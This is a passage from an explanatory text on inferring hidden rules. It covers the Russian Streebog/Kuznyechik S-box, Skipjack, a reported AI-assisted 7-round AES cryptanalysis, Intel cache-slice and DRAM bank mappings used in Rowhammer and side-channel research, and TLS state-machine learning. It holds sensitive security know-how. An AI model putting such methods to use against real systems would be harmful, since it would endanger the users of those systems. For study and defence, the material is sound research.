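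Kelly's theorem doesn't help here, because the competing explanations always predict the same actions, so no observation would force a change of mind. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge one another's motives must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that nobody can learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Their proof doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent. Examining the mechanism might show, for example, whether the agent compares moves by how likely they are to win, although rival accounts can fit the inside of a neural network too.

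## Ciphers: telling hidden design from chance

Two Russian cryptographic standards use the same table of 256 numbers, and its designers have never explained how they made it. Streebog, standardized in 2012, is a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Kuznyechik, standardized in 2015, is a block cipher, which scrambles blocks of data under a secret key. The table is an *S-box*, a lookup table that supplies the non-linear step. In the other steps, which are linear, each output bit is the XOR of certain input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, otherwise 0). If every step were linear, an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations, so much of the security depends on the S-box.

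Cipher designers normally explain their S-boxes. Perrin (2019), in *Streebog and Kuznyechik*, contrasts the Russian table with the S-box of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Its designers listed five criteria and chose a known construction that met the first three. They pointed out that its simple algebra might help an attacker and added a step to prevent this. They also noted that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could swap in a different S-box.

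The Russian designers printed only the numbers, which begin 252, 238, 221, 17. When cryptographers asked about them at conferences, the designers usually answered, in effect, that they had picked the table at random from some set, according to Perrin's *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020). They also said they had lost the program that generated it.

### Three decompositions of one table

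Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko published the first decomposition in 2016. For every choice of input bits and output bits, they counted how often the two sets have the same XOR. They plotted the counts for the Russian table as an image, which showed a regular pattern instead of the noise a random table produces. Starting from this pattern, they rebuilt the table from five smaller tables with 16 entries each, two multiplications, a switch and two linear maps. The decomposition allowed a much smaller and faster circuit, but it was an odd assortment of parts, and nothing in it explained why anyone would choose them.

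Perrin and Udovenko published a second decomposition in 2017. While studying BelT, the Belarusian standard cipher, they noticed that the Russian table shared some statistical traits with BelT's S-box, which is based on raising a number to successive powers. Their decomposition used one such exponentiation, one 16-entry table, a linear map and a little ordinary arithmetic.

Perrin then found a third, TKlog, published in 2019. All three are correct, just as several rules generate the bit-reversal table in *Bit Twiddling Hacks*.

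### TKlog step by step

The name combines TK26, the Russian committee that designed the standards, with "logarithm". TKlog treats the numbers 0 to 255 as a *finite field*, a number system in which one can add, multiply and divide without leaving the 256 numbers. Addition is XOR on each binary digit, so adding 5 (101) and 3 (011) gives 6 (110).

Multiplication follows from a rule for doubling, which is to double the number as usual and XOR the result with 285 if it is 256 or more. Repeated doubling from 1 gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 29, 58 and so on. In 255 doublings it reaches every number from 1 to 255 exactly once, ending back at 1. The *discrete logarithm* of *x* is the number of doublings it takes to reach *x*. The logarithm of 1 counts as 255 here.

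TKlog also needs two sets of constants:

- a function κ (kappa), which turns a number *n* from 0 to 15 into a byte. It starts with 252 and looks at the four binary digits of *n*. It XORs in 18 if the ones digit is 1, 38 if the twos digit is 1, 36 if the fours digit is 1, and 48 if the eights digit is 1;
- a shuffle *s* of the numbers 0 to 14, namely 0, 12, 9, 8, 7, 4, 14, 6, 5, 10, 2, 11, 1, 3, 13.

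To look up a number *x* other than 0:

1. Find the logarithm of *x* and divide it by 17, which gives a quotient *j* and a remainder *i*.
2. If *i* is 0, the output is κ(16 − *j*).
3. Otherwise, start from 1 and double 17 × *s*(*j*) times. The output is the result XOR κ(16 − *i*).

The output for 0 is κ(0), or 252.

For the last entry, *x* = 255, the logarithm is 175, which is 10 × 17 + 5, so *j* is 10 and *i* is 5. Because 11 is 8 + 2 + 1, κ(11) is 252 XOR 18 XOR 38 XOR 48, or 248. Counting from position 0, *s*(10) is 2, and starting from 1, 34 doublings give 78. The result is 248 XOR 78, or 182, which is the last number in the published table.

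The number 17 matters because 255 is 15 × 17. The 15 numbers whose logarithms are multiples of 17, together with 0, form a smaller field inside the large one. For each nonzero remainder *i*, the 15 inputs that share it have outputs equal to a nonzero member of the small field XOR one fixed number. The members come in the same order for every *i*, because *s* doesn't depend on *i*. Perrin calls this pattern a very strong algebraic structure.

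Perrin's page includes a short script that prints the whole table. Anyone can run it and compare the output with the standard, which settles whether the structure exists.

### The odds of a coincidence

A random table could have the TKlog form by luck, and the odds depend on how many such tables exist. There are 15! possible shuffles (about 2^40.3), 256 starting values for κ (2^8) and 16 suitable doubling rules (2^4). The other four constants in κ must be independent of one another and of the small field, which leaves 240 × 224 × 192 × 128 choices (about 2^30.3). Multiplying these counts gives about 2^82.6 TKlog tables.

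The S-box must be a permutation, in which each of the 256 numbers appears exactly once, because otherwise Kuznyechik couldn't decrypt. There are 256! permutations, or about 2^1684. The chance that a random one is a TKlog is therefore about 2^(82.6 − 1684), or 2^−1601, which Perrin compares to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

The obvious objection to this figure is that Perrin defined the TKlog family after years of studying this particular table. Every table belongs to some tiny family, even if it is the only member, and a random table is always very unlikely to fall in that family. After the designers insisted that TKlog was a coincidence, Xavier Bonnetain, Perrin and Shizhu Tian answered with a calculation that doesn't depend on the family. It counts every table that a program as short as the one found could implement.

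A compact C program for the TKlog recipe, including all its constants, takes 144 bytes, or 1,152 bits. Fewer than 2^1153 programs are that long or shorter. By the same counting as for the 53-character line that generates the bit-reversal table, at most one permutation in 2^531 has a C program this short, whatever method the program uses. The bound therefore covers every other family that Perrin might have proposed. C is also some forty years older than Streebog, so nobody could have tailored the language to the table.

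This generality lowers the figure by 1,070 bits, from 1,601 to 531, but the remaining odds are still negligible. The limits on proving complexity don't matter here because the argument requires only one short program, and a shorter one would strengthen it.

Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian also proposed a general measure for such evidence, the *anomaly*. For a given property of an S-box, it is

anomaly = −log₂(probability that a random permutation has the property at least as strongly).

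A property with an anomaly of 20 should turn up about once in 2^20 random tables, or about once in a million. The bit-reversal table has 16 entries equal to their own positions, which gives it an anomaly of about 46. The Russian table's program length gives an anomaly of at least 531. The measure works for statistical properties as well as recipes, but it is still open to the objection that the property was chosen afterwards. Someone who tests 1,000 properties and reports the most surprising one should subtract about 10 from its anomaly, since 1,000 is about 2^10.

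### Did the designers use TKlog?

The counting argument rules out both a uniformly random choice and the more plausible explanation that the designers generated many random tables and kept the one with the best security properties. Even if they had examined 2^80 tables, far more than anyone could have tested, the chance that any of them had such a short program would be below 2^−451.

The designers could still have chosen at random from a small set, by picking the constants of a TKlog at random, and their statement would then be literally true. Perrin thinks it would still be misleading. He compares it to someone who promises five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000, produces 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and explains, when told that these look suspicious, that they came from rolling dice. The designers had also said in informal discussions that they wanted to avoid a strong algebraic structure, which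 is hard to reconcile with a TKlog.

The identity claim needs a separate argument, because all three decompositions produce the same table and the counting argument can't distinguish between them. Perrin argues for TKlog because it is the simplest. Three equations describe it completely, and it has the fewest arbitrary constants. TKlog also accounts for the earlier work, since Perrin showed that every TKlog can be rewritten in a form similar to the 2016 decomposition and produces a similar visual pattern. So if the designers started from TKlog, the 2016 decomposition is a by-product.

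This is a good argument, though weaker than the one against chance. The short line of code that regenerates the bit-reversal table shows that a compact recipe need not be the one its maker had in mind. The original program would settle the matter, but when Perrin met the alleged designer at an ISO meeting in Paris in October 2019, the designer repeated that the choice was random and that the program had been lost.

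The structure was also hard to find for a table of only 256 entries. Specialists had the full table from 2012, published a first decomposition in 2016 and did not find TKlog until late 2017.

### What the hidden structure means for security

Perrin found no attack that uses TKlog, but one might exist. Arnaud Bannier showed in a 2017 thesis that a certain type of backdoor requires an S-box that maps groups of inputs to groups of outputs, where each group is a linear subspace shifted by XOR. The Russian table has such groups among its outputs, but its input groups come from multiplication, so it doesn't meet Bannier's condition.

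Streebog's linear step adds to the doubts. The standard gives it as a 64 × 64 grid of bits, 4,096 in all, but it is equivalent to an 8 × 8 grid of field elements, which takes only 512 bits. Perrin showed that the field is the same one TKlog uses. The linear step interacts with the S-box's groups in a way that Perrin couldn't fully explain, and nobody has worked out how the designers chose the 64 field elements.

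Jian Guo and colleagues had already found a weakness in the longer version of Streebog in 2014. For extremely long messages, their attack takes about 2^266 steps instead of 2^512 to find a second message with the same fingerprint. It exploits the way Streebog counts message blocks and would work with any S-box.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included Streebog in its hash-function standard in 2018, shortly before Perrin published TKlog. The designers were also seeking approval for Kuznyechik, but ISO's 2021 amendment to its block-cipher standard added the Chinese cipher SM4 and not Kuznyechik. Perrin advised against using or standardising either Russian algorithm until the designers explained their whole design process. He thought it mattered more whether the structure could lead to an attack than whether there was a deliberate backdoor.

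### Skipjack: a design goal without a formula

The US National Security Agency designed the block cipher Skipjack in secret and published it in 1998, also without explaining its S-box. Biryukov and Perrin analysed this S-box in 2015, before they turned to the Russian one. They looked at its linear approximations, which a designer wants to keep weak. For a given choice of input and output bits, the XOR of the input bits should equal the XOR of the output bits for about 128 of the 256 inputs, and attackers look for large deviations from 128.

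In a random permutation, the largest deviation is usually around 34. In Skipjack's table it is 28, and only three approximations reach it. The probability that a random permutation does this well is about 2^−55, an anomaly of about 55. The agency could hardly have tested 2^55 random tables at the time, so it must have had a method for improving them. Biryukov and Perrin proposed an algorithm that produces tables with very similar properties.

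They didn't find a short recipe for Skipjack's S-box, and there may not be one. Knowing that a table is the best of 2^55 candidates shortens its description by only about 55 bits out of 1,684. The S-box was clearly designed, yet as far as anyone knows it is nearly as incompressible as a random table. An investigator who assumed that signs of design meant there was a hidden formula could have searched for one indefinitely.

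### A shortcut through seven rounds of AES

The S-box of AES has a simple, well-known structure, and for decades the question has been whether it helps an attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to exploit the structure in a weakened version of the cipher.

AES treats a block of data as 16 bytes and repeats the same round several times. Each round applies the S-box to every byte, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and XORs in key material. With a 128-bit key, AES has ten rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. For seven rounds, the best attack with the same amount of data was one that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean described in 2013, which takes as long as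 2^99 encryptions.

They use a *meet-in-the-middle* attack. The attacker gets the key's owner to encrypt sets of 256 messages that differ in a single byte inside the cipher. Across the middle four rounds, the resulting values of one byte can form only a small fraction of all conceivable patterns. The attacker lists the possible patterns in advance in a huge table, then guesses just enough of the key to undo the outer rounds and checks whether the pattern appears in the table. For each candidate pair of messages, this takes 2^24 guesses: 2^8 for the key bytes at the start, 2^8 for those at the end, and 2^8 for one more byte just beyond the middle rounds, behind a single S-box.

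Mythos Preview found a way to avoid guessing that last byte, which it called the Möbius Bridge. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, give the derivation. The AES S-box is

S(*t*) = L(1/*t*) ⊕ 99,

where ⊕ is XOR, 1/*t* is the inverse of *t* in a 256-element field, and L is a linear map that anyone can undo. Suppose that a byte has the value *a* in one message and *a* ⊕ *d* in another. The attacker sees S(*a*) ⊕ *k* and S(*a* ⊕ *d*) ⊕ *k*, where *k* is the unknown key byte, and proceeds as follows:

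1. XOR the two values. Both *k* and 99 cancel, which leaves L(1/*a* ⊕ 1/(*a* ⊕ *d*)).
2. Undo L. What remains is 1/*a* ⊕ 1/(*a* ⊕ *d*), which equals *d*/(*a*(*a* ⊕ *d*)).
3. Take the inverse. The result is *g* = *a*²/*d* ⊕ *a*.

The attacker can compute *g* from the encrypted messages and has a table, prepared in advance, of the differences *d*. The 255 values of *g* are the 255 values of 1/*d*, all multiplied by the same unknown *a*² and then XORed with the same unknown *a*. (Functions that combine inversion with multiplication and XOR by constants are called Möbius transformations, hence the name.) The attacker therefore needs a fingerprint of the whole set that doesn't depend on *a* or on the order of the values. XORing two *g* values cancels the *a*, and dividing one such XOR by another cancels the *a*². The full method combines all 255 values so that their order doesn't matter.

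This reduces the number of guesses from 2^24 to 2^16, a factor of 256, but computing the simplest version of the fingerprint takes long enough to cancel the gain. The model found faster ways to compute it. The final time is between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts operations, which makes the attack roughly 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor.

The gain is smaller by other measures. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages, so the main obstacle is obtaining the data rather than doing the computation. If one instead balances data, time and memory to minimize the largest of the three, that maximum falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), calls the work a modest constant-factor improvement and notes that the speed-up is only theoretical, since nobody can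 run an attack of this size.

Nasr and Carlini checked the attack in other ways. They proved that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint, and gave a computer-checked proof that wrong keys almost never do. They timed the two basic operations of both the old and the new attack. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key they already knew, and it recovered the key. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it worked.

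### The guesses that failed

In the first runs, the model barely searched and reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem as impossible, and later sent a few more messages asking for something new and worth publishing. Anthropic estimates the cost at about $100,000.

Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes the run in which the idea appeared. The model edited this record for clarity, keeping every action but summarising the programs and their output, so hindsight may have made the reasoning look tidier. The experiments and their numbers are firmer evidence than the reasoning.

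The run began with a different task, to invent a new kind of attack on six rounds. The instructions ruled out five known families of attack as the main approach, including the meet-in-the-middle attacks that the bridge later improved. Other agents had already tried about 200 variants from those families, and none beat the best published attack.

The model considered well over a dozen quantities to track through the rounds and rejected most of them by reasoning alone. For example, it rejected tracking the sum and product of two bytes. Both change predictably under inversion, but together they determine the two bytes, so tracking them is no simpler than tracking the bytes themselves.

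It settled on the *cross-ratio* of four bytes,

(*a* ⊕ *c*)(*b* ⊕ *d*) / ((*a* ⊕ *d*)(*b* ⊕ *c*)),

which doesn't change when one inverts all four, multiplies them by the same number or XORs them with the same key byte. The only part of the S-box that disturbs it is L. The model encrypted sets of four messages that differed in one byte. After two rounds, all four bytes in each column of the block had the same cross-ratio, in 1,000 trials out of 1,000. After three rounds the pattern was gone. Even the two-round pattern turned out to be a by-product of the way AES spreads a single changed byte, which cryptographers already understood.

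A statistical trace seemed at first to persist beyond round two. A test for uneven cross-ratios gave scores above 22,000 for rounds three to six, where an even distribution would score about 255. The model soon found that this was the wrong chance comparison. Four random bytes sometimes include two equal ones, which forces the cross-ratio to particular values such as 0. In 2 million random trials this should produce about 15,625 zeros, and the experiment produced between 15,300 and 15,700. Another spike came from a bug in which the code used one legitimate value as an error marker. The scores also barely changed from round three to round six, whereas a real trace of the cipher's structure should fade.

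Another anomaly was real. The model made a grid with a row for each of 256 related messages and a column for each of the block's 16 bytes, added a column of ones, and counted how many of the 17 columns were linearly independent. After three rounds the count was sometimes 16, which has a probability of about 2^−240 for random columns. In a larger experiment, the count was below 17 in 745 of 50,000 trials (1.49%).

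The model eventually derived the cause. The mixing step multiplies bytes by 1, 2 or 3, and it uses the factor 1 twice in each column, so two bytes in a column sometimes become identical. There are four such pairs, each with a 1 in 256 chance of matching, which gives a predicted rate of 1.56%. The pattern was a special case of something an earlier agent had found, and it disappeared after four rounds. It was very unlikely under chance and did come from real structure, but that structure was useless for an attack.

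At this point the model concluded that L would destroy anything based on the field's multiplication within a round or two. The bridge relies on the same property of inversion as the cross-ratio, but L doesn't stop it, because the property has to survive only one S-box and the attacker can undo L there. The model had looked for a pattern that lasted through the cipher, but the useful one covered a single step of an existing attack.

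### What this means for full AES

The attack doesn't threaten AES as people use it. It works on only seven of the ten rounds, and even that takes 2^105 encryptions (about 4 × 10^31), far more than anyone can run. Nasr and Carlini say the best single-key attacks on the full cipher still take about a quarter of the work of trying every key, a saving of about two bits.

An attacker also can't easily repeat the bridge to reach further. The key byte it eliminates is the only one separated from the middle rounds by a single S-box. Every other key byte acts through at least one mixing step, which combines four bytes, so the algebra no longer works. Nasr and Carlini conclude that the same trick can't remove a second key byte. AES has a very simple component but, as far as anyone has found, no simple overall description that would help an attacker, and its security margin is still an empirical matter.

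According to Cryptography Engineering, ciphers of this type should hold up well because their designers build structures that are quick to apply and messy to untangle. Public-key schemes, such as digital signatures, can't be messy in the same way, because they need a mathematical object with enough structure that the holder of a secret can reverse a calculation nobody else can.

Mythos Preview's other main result of July 2026 was of this kind. HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard, relies on a disguised lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) being hard to recognise. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found. In about 60 hours, the model found one that two years of expert review had missed. According to Anthropic,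 this cuts the expected computation needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38. That attack does run, and anyone can check that it recovers a key.

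## Chips, protocols and disguised programs

Anyone can read all 256 entries of the Russian S-box. A rule inside a processor can cover hundreds of millions of memory locations, and an investigator has to measure the result for each one. Researchers therefore guess the form of the rule and measure only enough to fill in the details. A good guess can reduce hundreds of millions of measurements to a few dozen, but a rule based on a bad guess may still fit all of those few dozen.

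### Cache slices

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Since 2011 Intel has divided the largest cache in its processors into *slices*, one per core, and an unpublished rule assigns each memory address to a slice. Programs that share a cache can leak information to one another. Security researchers want to know the rule because it helps people exploit these leaks and design defences against them.

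*Reverse Engineering Intel Last-Level Cache Complex Addressing Using Performance Counters*, published in 2015 by Maurice, Le Scouarnec and colleagues, describes a direct way to find which slice of the cache an address belongs to. Intel's processors contain counters that record the activity of each slice. The researchers accessed one address 10,000 times, noted which counter rose most, and repeated this for other addresses to build a table. Mapping one gigabyte of memory took almost 45 minutes, so a machine with 256 gigabytes would take about eight days.

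A complete table shows where every address goes, but it is bulky, and finding the shortest formula for an arbitrary table is computationally hard. A standard program for the job had run for more than 2,000 hours on 100 million lines of such a table without producing a result. The researchers made progress by looking at the table themselves. On a four-core processor, the slice numbers kept appearing in the orders 0123, 1032, 2301 and 3210. Each order results from XORing 0, 1, 2 and 3 with a fixed number, which suggested that the whole rule consisted of XORs of address bits.

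A toy version with four address bits, *a*₃*a*₂*a*₁*a*₀, and two slices shows how much this helps. There are 16 addresses, so 2^16 (65,536) different rules could divide them between slice 0 and slice 1. Only 32 of those rules are XORs of address bits, if each rule counts again with its slice numbers swapped. Five measurements are enough to single out one of the 32:

| Address | Slice |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 |
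| 0001 | 1 |
| 0010 | 0 |
| 0100 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0 |

Each of the last four addresses differs from 0000 in one bit. Changing *a*₀ or *a*₂ changes the slice, and changing *a*₁ or *a*₃ doesn't, so the rule must be *a*₀ ⊕ *a*₂. This rule predicts the slices of the 11 unmeasured addresses.

However, the rule "1 if *a*₀ or *a*₂ is 1" gives the same five results. It differs from the XOR rule only at the four addresses where both bits are 1, and none of those is in the table. If the hidden rule is an XOR, the five measurements are enough to identify it, but they can't confirm that it is an XOR.

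On a real machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, 29 address bits matter, so the same procedure takes 30 measurements instead of 537 million. Maurice and colleagues used it on eight processors with two, four or eight cores, and it took between a few seconds and five minutes. They point out that it works only for XORs. Their evidence that the functions were XORs came from the first four-core processor. They had worked out two rules for it by hand, each an XOR of 17 address bits, and compared them with the entire measured table. They also found that all processors with the same number of cores used the same functions, whatever the product range. Such agreement would have been unlikely if the functions were not XORs.

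#### A blind spot that several groups shared

Ralf Hund and colleagues had published a different function for a four-core Intel processor in 2013. It used only address bits 17 and above, and later work by other groups seemed to confirm that the lower bits weren't used. All these groups had looked for addresses that map to the same place in the cache. Such addresses always agree in bits 6 to 16, because those bits determine the position within a slice. If the slice rule also uses bits 6 to 16, their contribution is the same for every address being compared, so the method can't detect it.

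The counters don't have this limitation, and they showed that the lower bits do matter. The agreement between the earlier groups was weak evidence because they shared a method and therefore its limitation. The incomplete function was still good enough for practical use. In a test on a cache that holds 20 items per position, the researchers needed 24 accesses to push an item out with Hund's function and 23 with their own.

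### Six cores, and a rule that XORs can't express

XOR rules always divide addresses evenly among a power-of-two number of outcomes, so no set of XORs can spread addresses evenly over six slices. Maurice and colleagues left the rule for their six-core processor as a table. *Cracking Intel Sandy Bridge's Cache Hash Function* (2015) reduces the rule for a four-core processor to a simple formula, but gives the six-core rule as 32 mapping tables.

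In *Mapping the Intel Last-Level Cache*, Yarom, Ge and colleagues found a shorter description for one six-core model. They identified slices by timing, since each core reaches its own slice fastest (in 42 processor cycles on average, compared with up to 54 for the others). The slice assignments came in blocks of 128 consecutive *lines*, the 64-byte units in which a cache stores data. Within each block, slices 0 to 3 received 21 lines each and slices 4 and 5 received 22 each.

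The blocks used 128 different orders, but for any two blocks there was a number *I* such that the line at position *d* in one belonged to the same slice as the line at position *d* ⊕ *I* in the other. For example, if *I* is 1, each pair of neighbouring lines swaps places. The researchers chose one block as a reference and labelled every other block with its *I*. The labels turned out to be XORs of the higher address bits.

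The complete rule therefore has two stages. Seven XORs first reduce an address to a number from 0 to 127, and a small non-linear circuit then turns that number into a slice from 0 to 5. Writing out which of 29 address bits each XOR uses takes 203 bits, and a table for the second stage takes at most 384 more. A full table covering 32 gigabytes of memory would take about 1.6 billion bits. The XOR assumption held for all but the second stage, which the researchers reduced to a table that fits on a few lines.

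Yarom and colleagues could have chosen any other block as the reference and found a different pair of stages with the same overall result. So the measurements establish what the rule does but not how Intel's engineers wired it. The researchers also caution that they studied only one processor model.

*Efficient and Generic Microarchitectural Hash-Function Recovery* (Gerlach, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) later introduced an automated method that doesn't require linear rules. It recovered three previously unknown non-linear functions in AMD and Intel processors. A subsequent method cut the time needed from days to minutes by assuming the structure typical of these functions.

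### Memory banks

A computer's main memory has a similar hidden rule, which assigns each address to one of the *banks* in the memory chips. A bank is a grid of rows and columns, and only one of its rows can be open at a time. Reading alternately from two addresses in different rows of the same bank is slow, because each read has to close the other's row. Researchers need the assignment rule to study Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which rapid access to some rows corrupts data in neighbouring ones.

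Timing shows only whether two addresses share a bank, not which bank it is. The toy example can be adapted to this. Suppose that two rules, *a*₀ ⊕ *a*₂ and *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₃, number four banks, and that timing reveals two pairs of addresses that share a bank:

- 0000 and 0101, which differ in *a*₀ and *a*₂;
- 0000 and 1010, which differ in *a*₁ and *a*₃.

A valid XOR rule must give the same result for both members of a pair, so it must use an even number of the bits in which they differ. The first pair differs in *a*₀ and *a*₂, so the rule uses both of those bits or neither. The second differs in *a*₁ and *a*₃, so the same applies to them. That leaves three rules: *a*₀ ⊕ *a*₂, *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₃, and the XOR of all four bits. Any two of these rules sort the 16 addresses into the same four banks, and the choice of which two to use changes only how the banks are numbered.

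In *DRAMA*, Pessl, Gruss and colleagues (2015) based a widely used tool on this idea. Their program collects sets of addresses that share a bank, then tries every XOR of one address bit, of two bits, and so on. It keeps those that are constant within each set but not across all the sets, and drops any that are combinations of shorter ones. The researchers expected XORs because Intel had used them in earlier memory controllers and in its caches. The assumption held on all eleven systems they tested, which included PCs, a two-processor server and smartphones. Where they could, they checked the results by probing the memory socket and reading the bank signals with an oscilloscope. They warned that the assumption might fail on machines with three memory channels, a number that, like six, isn't a power of two. They had not tested any such machines.

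#### Errors in the measurements

Trying every combination becomes slow as the number of bits grows, since *k* bits have 2^*k* − 1 possible XORs. *Knock-Knock* (2025) instead solves the constraints from all the pairs at once as a system of linear equations, as in the toy example. This is fast, but one bad measurement can remove half of the mapping. If noise makes 0000 and 0001 seem to share a bank, a rule can't use *a*₀, so it can't use *a*₂ either, and only *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₃ is left.

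*ABLE* (Wen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 2% of the pairs that appeared to share a bank on its Intel and AMD machines did not. At a 2% error rate, a sample of 100 pairs is free of errors only about 13% of the time. *Knock-Knock*'s method solves many samples and takes a vote, but it still recovered no valid mapping on these machines. It succeeded when the researchers used a mapping they already knew to remove the false pairs, so the XOR assumption was correct and noise had caused the failure. Someone without the known mapping might have concluded that the rule wasn't made of XORs.

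In *Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep*, Zhang and Harris (2026) used the same equations on two small ARM computers and added a way to choose between rival answers. They tried many cut-offs for what counts as a slow access, which gave five different sets of rules on one machine, a Jetson Orin Nano. For each set, they predicted which pairs of addresses share a bank, then checked with fresh timings whether those pairs were slow and the others fast. A set of seven rules passed 99.7% of these checks at the best cut-off, and sets with fewer rules did much worse.

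They then removed the seven rules one at a time. Without one rule, the remaining six merge the banks in twos, so about half of the supposed same-bank pairs are really in different banks. The pass rate should therefore fall by half, to 49.8%, and the measured rate was very close to that for each rule. This test shows that every rule in the set contributes, so it is stricter than checking only whether the set as a whole fits.

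#### Any equivalent answer will do

Even this test can't show which rules the hardware computes, because an equivalent set, like the alternative pairs in the toy example, would also pass. The difference doesn't matter for Rowhammer research. Wen and colleagues say that exact recovery is unnecessary, so they look for whichever equivalent set is easiest to find. They choose one in which each rule has an *anchor*, an address bit that no other rule uses. To place any remaining bit, they flip it together with different combinations of anchors until one leaves the bank unchanged, repeating each test on several pairs and taking a majority vote. The method succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs on 12 Intel and AMD configurations.

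An earlier tool, from *ρHammer* (2025), makes a narrower assumption about pairs of bits. It flips two bits together and checks that the bank doesn't change. In the toy example, this correctly matches *a*₀ with *a*₂ and *a*₁ with *a*₃. But a rule that consists of a single bit has no second bit to match, and a bit that appears in several rules interferes with the test. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the tool worked only on the two configurations with neither complication and failed on the other ten. All 12 mappings were made of XORs, so the failures came from the extra assumption about pairs.

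Some questions do depend on the exact rules. *Sudoku* (2025) notes that methods based on bank conflicts generally can't tell which function selects the channel, the rank (a group of chips that work together) or the bank group. Pessl and colleagues could only guess this from timing and needed the oscilloscope to determine it.

### A missing offset on AMD processors

The tool from *DRAMA* didn't work on AMD's Zen processors, where it found either no rules or too few to distinguish the banks. Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues (2024), in *ZenHammer*, traced part of the problem to noise and wrote a timing routine that separated slow accesses from fast ones more clearly. They still found too few rules when they used the whole memory, but the search succeeded when they restricted it to blocks of 256 megabytes.

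This was a useful clue, because a rule that works in every small region but not across them is probably close to correct. The researchers took a set of addresses that share a bank and applied one of the incomplete rules to each. If the true mapping consisted only of XORs, any XOR rule would give either the same result for the whole set or 0 for half of it and 1 for the other half. The actual split was uneven, so the true mapping could not consist of XORs alone.

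The cause was the range of addresses that computers reserve just below 4 gigabytes for devices such as graphics cards. The memory that would have had those addresses needs different ones. AMD's processors appear to shift all addresses above 4 gigabytes by a fixed amount, so the controller subtracts a constant before applying the XORs. Subtraction isn't linear in the XOR sense because of borrowing. For instance, subtracting 1 from binary 1001 changes one digit, but subtracting 1 from 1000 changes all four. The constants on the three test systems were 512, 768 and 1,024 megabytes, all multiples of 256 megabytes. Within one of the small blocks, the subtraction therefore changes the same high digits for every address, and an XOR rule still works.

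Adding an adjustable constant to a failed theory can make it fit anything. Jattke and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the constant from other information. On the Zen 2 system, the device range begins at 3,584 megabytes, and 4,096 − 3,584 gives the required 512. The same calculation gave the right constant on the other two systems. With the correction, the search recovered complete mappings for every memory configuration they tried on the three systems, and oscilloscope measurements confirmed the mappings.

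### Network protocols

Computers that communicate over a network have to exchange messages in an agreed order. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, begins with a *handshake* in which the two sides choose a cipher, establish keys and then switch on encryption. A program that implements TLS has to track its progress through the handshake, so researchers assume that few states matter, model the program as a small finite automaton and try to learn its states by sending messages.

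According to *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* (2024), the learning program starts with an empty machine, repeatedly proposes and refines a model, and stops when it finds no more counterexamples. The classic method, Dana Angluin's algorithm L* (1987), treats two message histories as leading to the same state until some continuation produces different replies, and it proposes the smallest machine that fits its observations.

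A simple server might accept two messages, "log in" (with a valid password) and "read", and let visitors read only after they log in. Because "read" gets different replies before and after "log in", the learner's model needs two states. But if a bug makes the server hand over the file on the third "read" in a row, even without a login, a learner that tests only sequences of up to two messages will miss it, since the two-state machine explains every reply. Three consecutive "read" messages would reveal the bug, but the earlier replies give no particular reason to try them. Moore's theorem describes this limitation.

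In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll applied this approach to widely used TLS implementations. Each had a different state machine, although all were supposed to follow the same standard. The researchers looked for states and transitions that the standard doesn't call for, and found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's TLS library. The Java library would complete a handshake without the message that switches on encryption, and then accept unencrypted data. In GnuTLS, an optional message in the middle of the handshake led to a parallel set of states in which the library had discarded its record of the earlier messages, so its final integrity check didn't cover them.

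These flaws were visible because the learned machines were small enough to draw on a page. The learning algorithm doesn't have to recognize flaws, because a person compares the diagram with the standard, notices an extra path, and works out by hand whether anyone could exploit it.

Other researchers have since used the method on related software. *Identification of Bugs and Vulnerabilities in TLS Implementation for Windows Operating System* (2019) applies it to Microsoft's TLS implementation, and *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2021) cites studies of SSH, OpenVPN, TCP and biometric passports. In 2020 Paul Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues learned models of 13 implementations of DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that may lose messages. They found four serious vulnerabilities, including one that let a client bypass authentication in Java's library.

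Even with enough states, the method can miss flaws because the learner sends messages only from a fixed list, and the model describes only what happens with those. A flaw that depends on an unusual message length or a damaged field won't appear. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) says that state-based testing looks for errors in the order of steps, not for the buffer overflows that ordinary random testing is good at finding. It also says active learning is suitable only for protocols whose state space isn't very complex.

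Some tools overcome the limits of outside testing by looking inside the program. *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* describes several that monitor the variables in which most implementations store their current state. If such a variable changes but the replies don't, there may be another state to explore. In the imaginary server, a counter of refused requests would reveal the bug after the first "read".

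### Disguised programs

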